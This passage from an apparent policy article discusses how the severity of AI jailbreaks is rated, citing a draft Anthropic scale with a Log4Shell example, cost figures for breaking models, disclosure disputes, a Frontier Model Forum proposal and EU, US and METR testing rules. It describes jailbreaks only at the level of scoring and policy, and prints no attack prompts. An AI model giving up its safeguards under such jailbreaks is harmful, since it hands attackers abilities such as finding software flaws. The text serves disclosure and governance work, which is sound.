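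The developer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. It can then raise that level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but it can't lower it. Being able to raise the level partly addresses the problem with applying the universal standard to hacking. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

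Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

On Anthropic's evidence, "fix this code" would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. An official who suspected that the request could release abilities unique to Fable 5 would give it a higher first score, and it would then also rate as more serious on discoverability, because newspapers had printed it. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test whether the technique could find flaws that other models miss.

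When companies judge a jailbreak by comparison with other models, it counts as less serious once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single decision, because the attacker could use the competitor's model instead. But if every company reasons this way, none has much reason to fix a weakness they share.

The differences between companies are large enough for this to matter. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that the two weaker models in the comparison by Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each cost under $300 to break.

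It also matters who does the scoring. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has reported many jailbreaks to developers. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. A shared scale would make such disputes clearer, but it would not resolve them if the company whose model failed also chose the scores.

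On 10 November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the system grades jailbreaks by the abilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match parts of Anthropic's draft, so the proposal is probably a later version of the promised framework. It is still a proposal from the companies whose models it would rate, and it does not require governments to wait for a high score before acting.

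### What current rules count as adequate testing

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It sets no minimum number of attacks or testers. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which calls for safeguards sufficiently robust against pressure such as jailbreaking. The code largely leaves developers to define their own risk levels and justify the risk they accept. A developer could therefore know of a narrow jailbreak and still comply if it could explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

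METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for companies that have to produce a safety framework. The August version (METR, 2025) includes independent outside assessments, a review at least once a year, and deadlines for reporting serious incidents that vary with the severity of the incident. These deadlines apply to incidents, while Anthropic's scale rates what a jailbreak would let an attacker do.

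The November version draws mainly on the European code and partly on California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the rules, and does not believe it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could therefore do roughly what the law requires and still fall well short of what METR would recommend.

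In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up government testing of the most advanced models before release. Axios reports that the testing is voluntary and that the order deliberately avoids a licensing system. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models by letter. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it done through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

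When the models returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments, which come from only one company, give officials more chance to find a bypass before a model is released, but they don't specify which bypasses should stop a release.

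FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published alongside its leaderboard, is one possible minimum. It consists entirely of defences that at least some developers already run in their products. A model could meet this standard and still have jailbreaks, but a developer that failed it would have to explain why it had left out a protection its competitors had shown to be practical.
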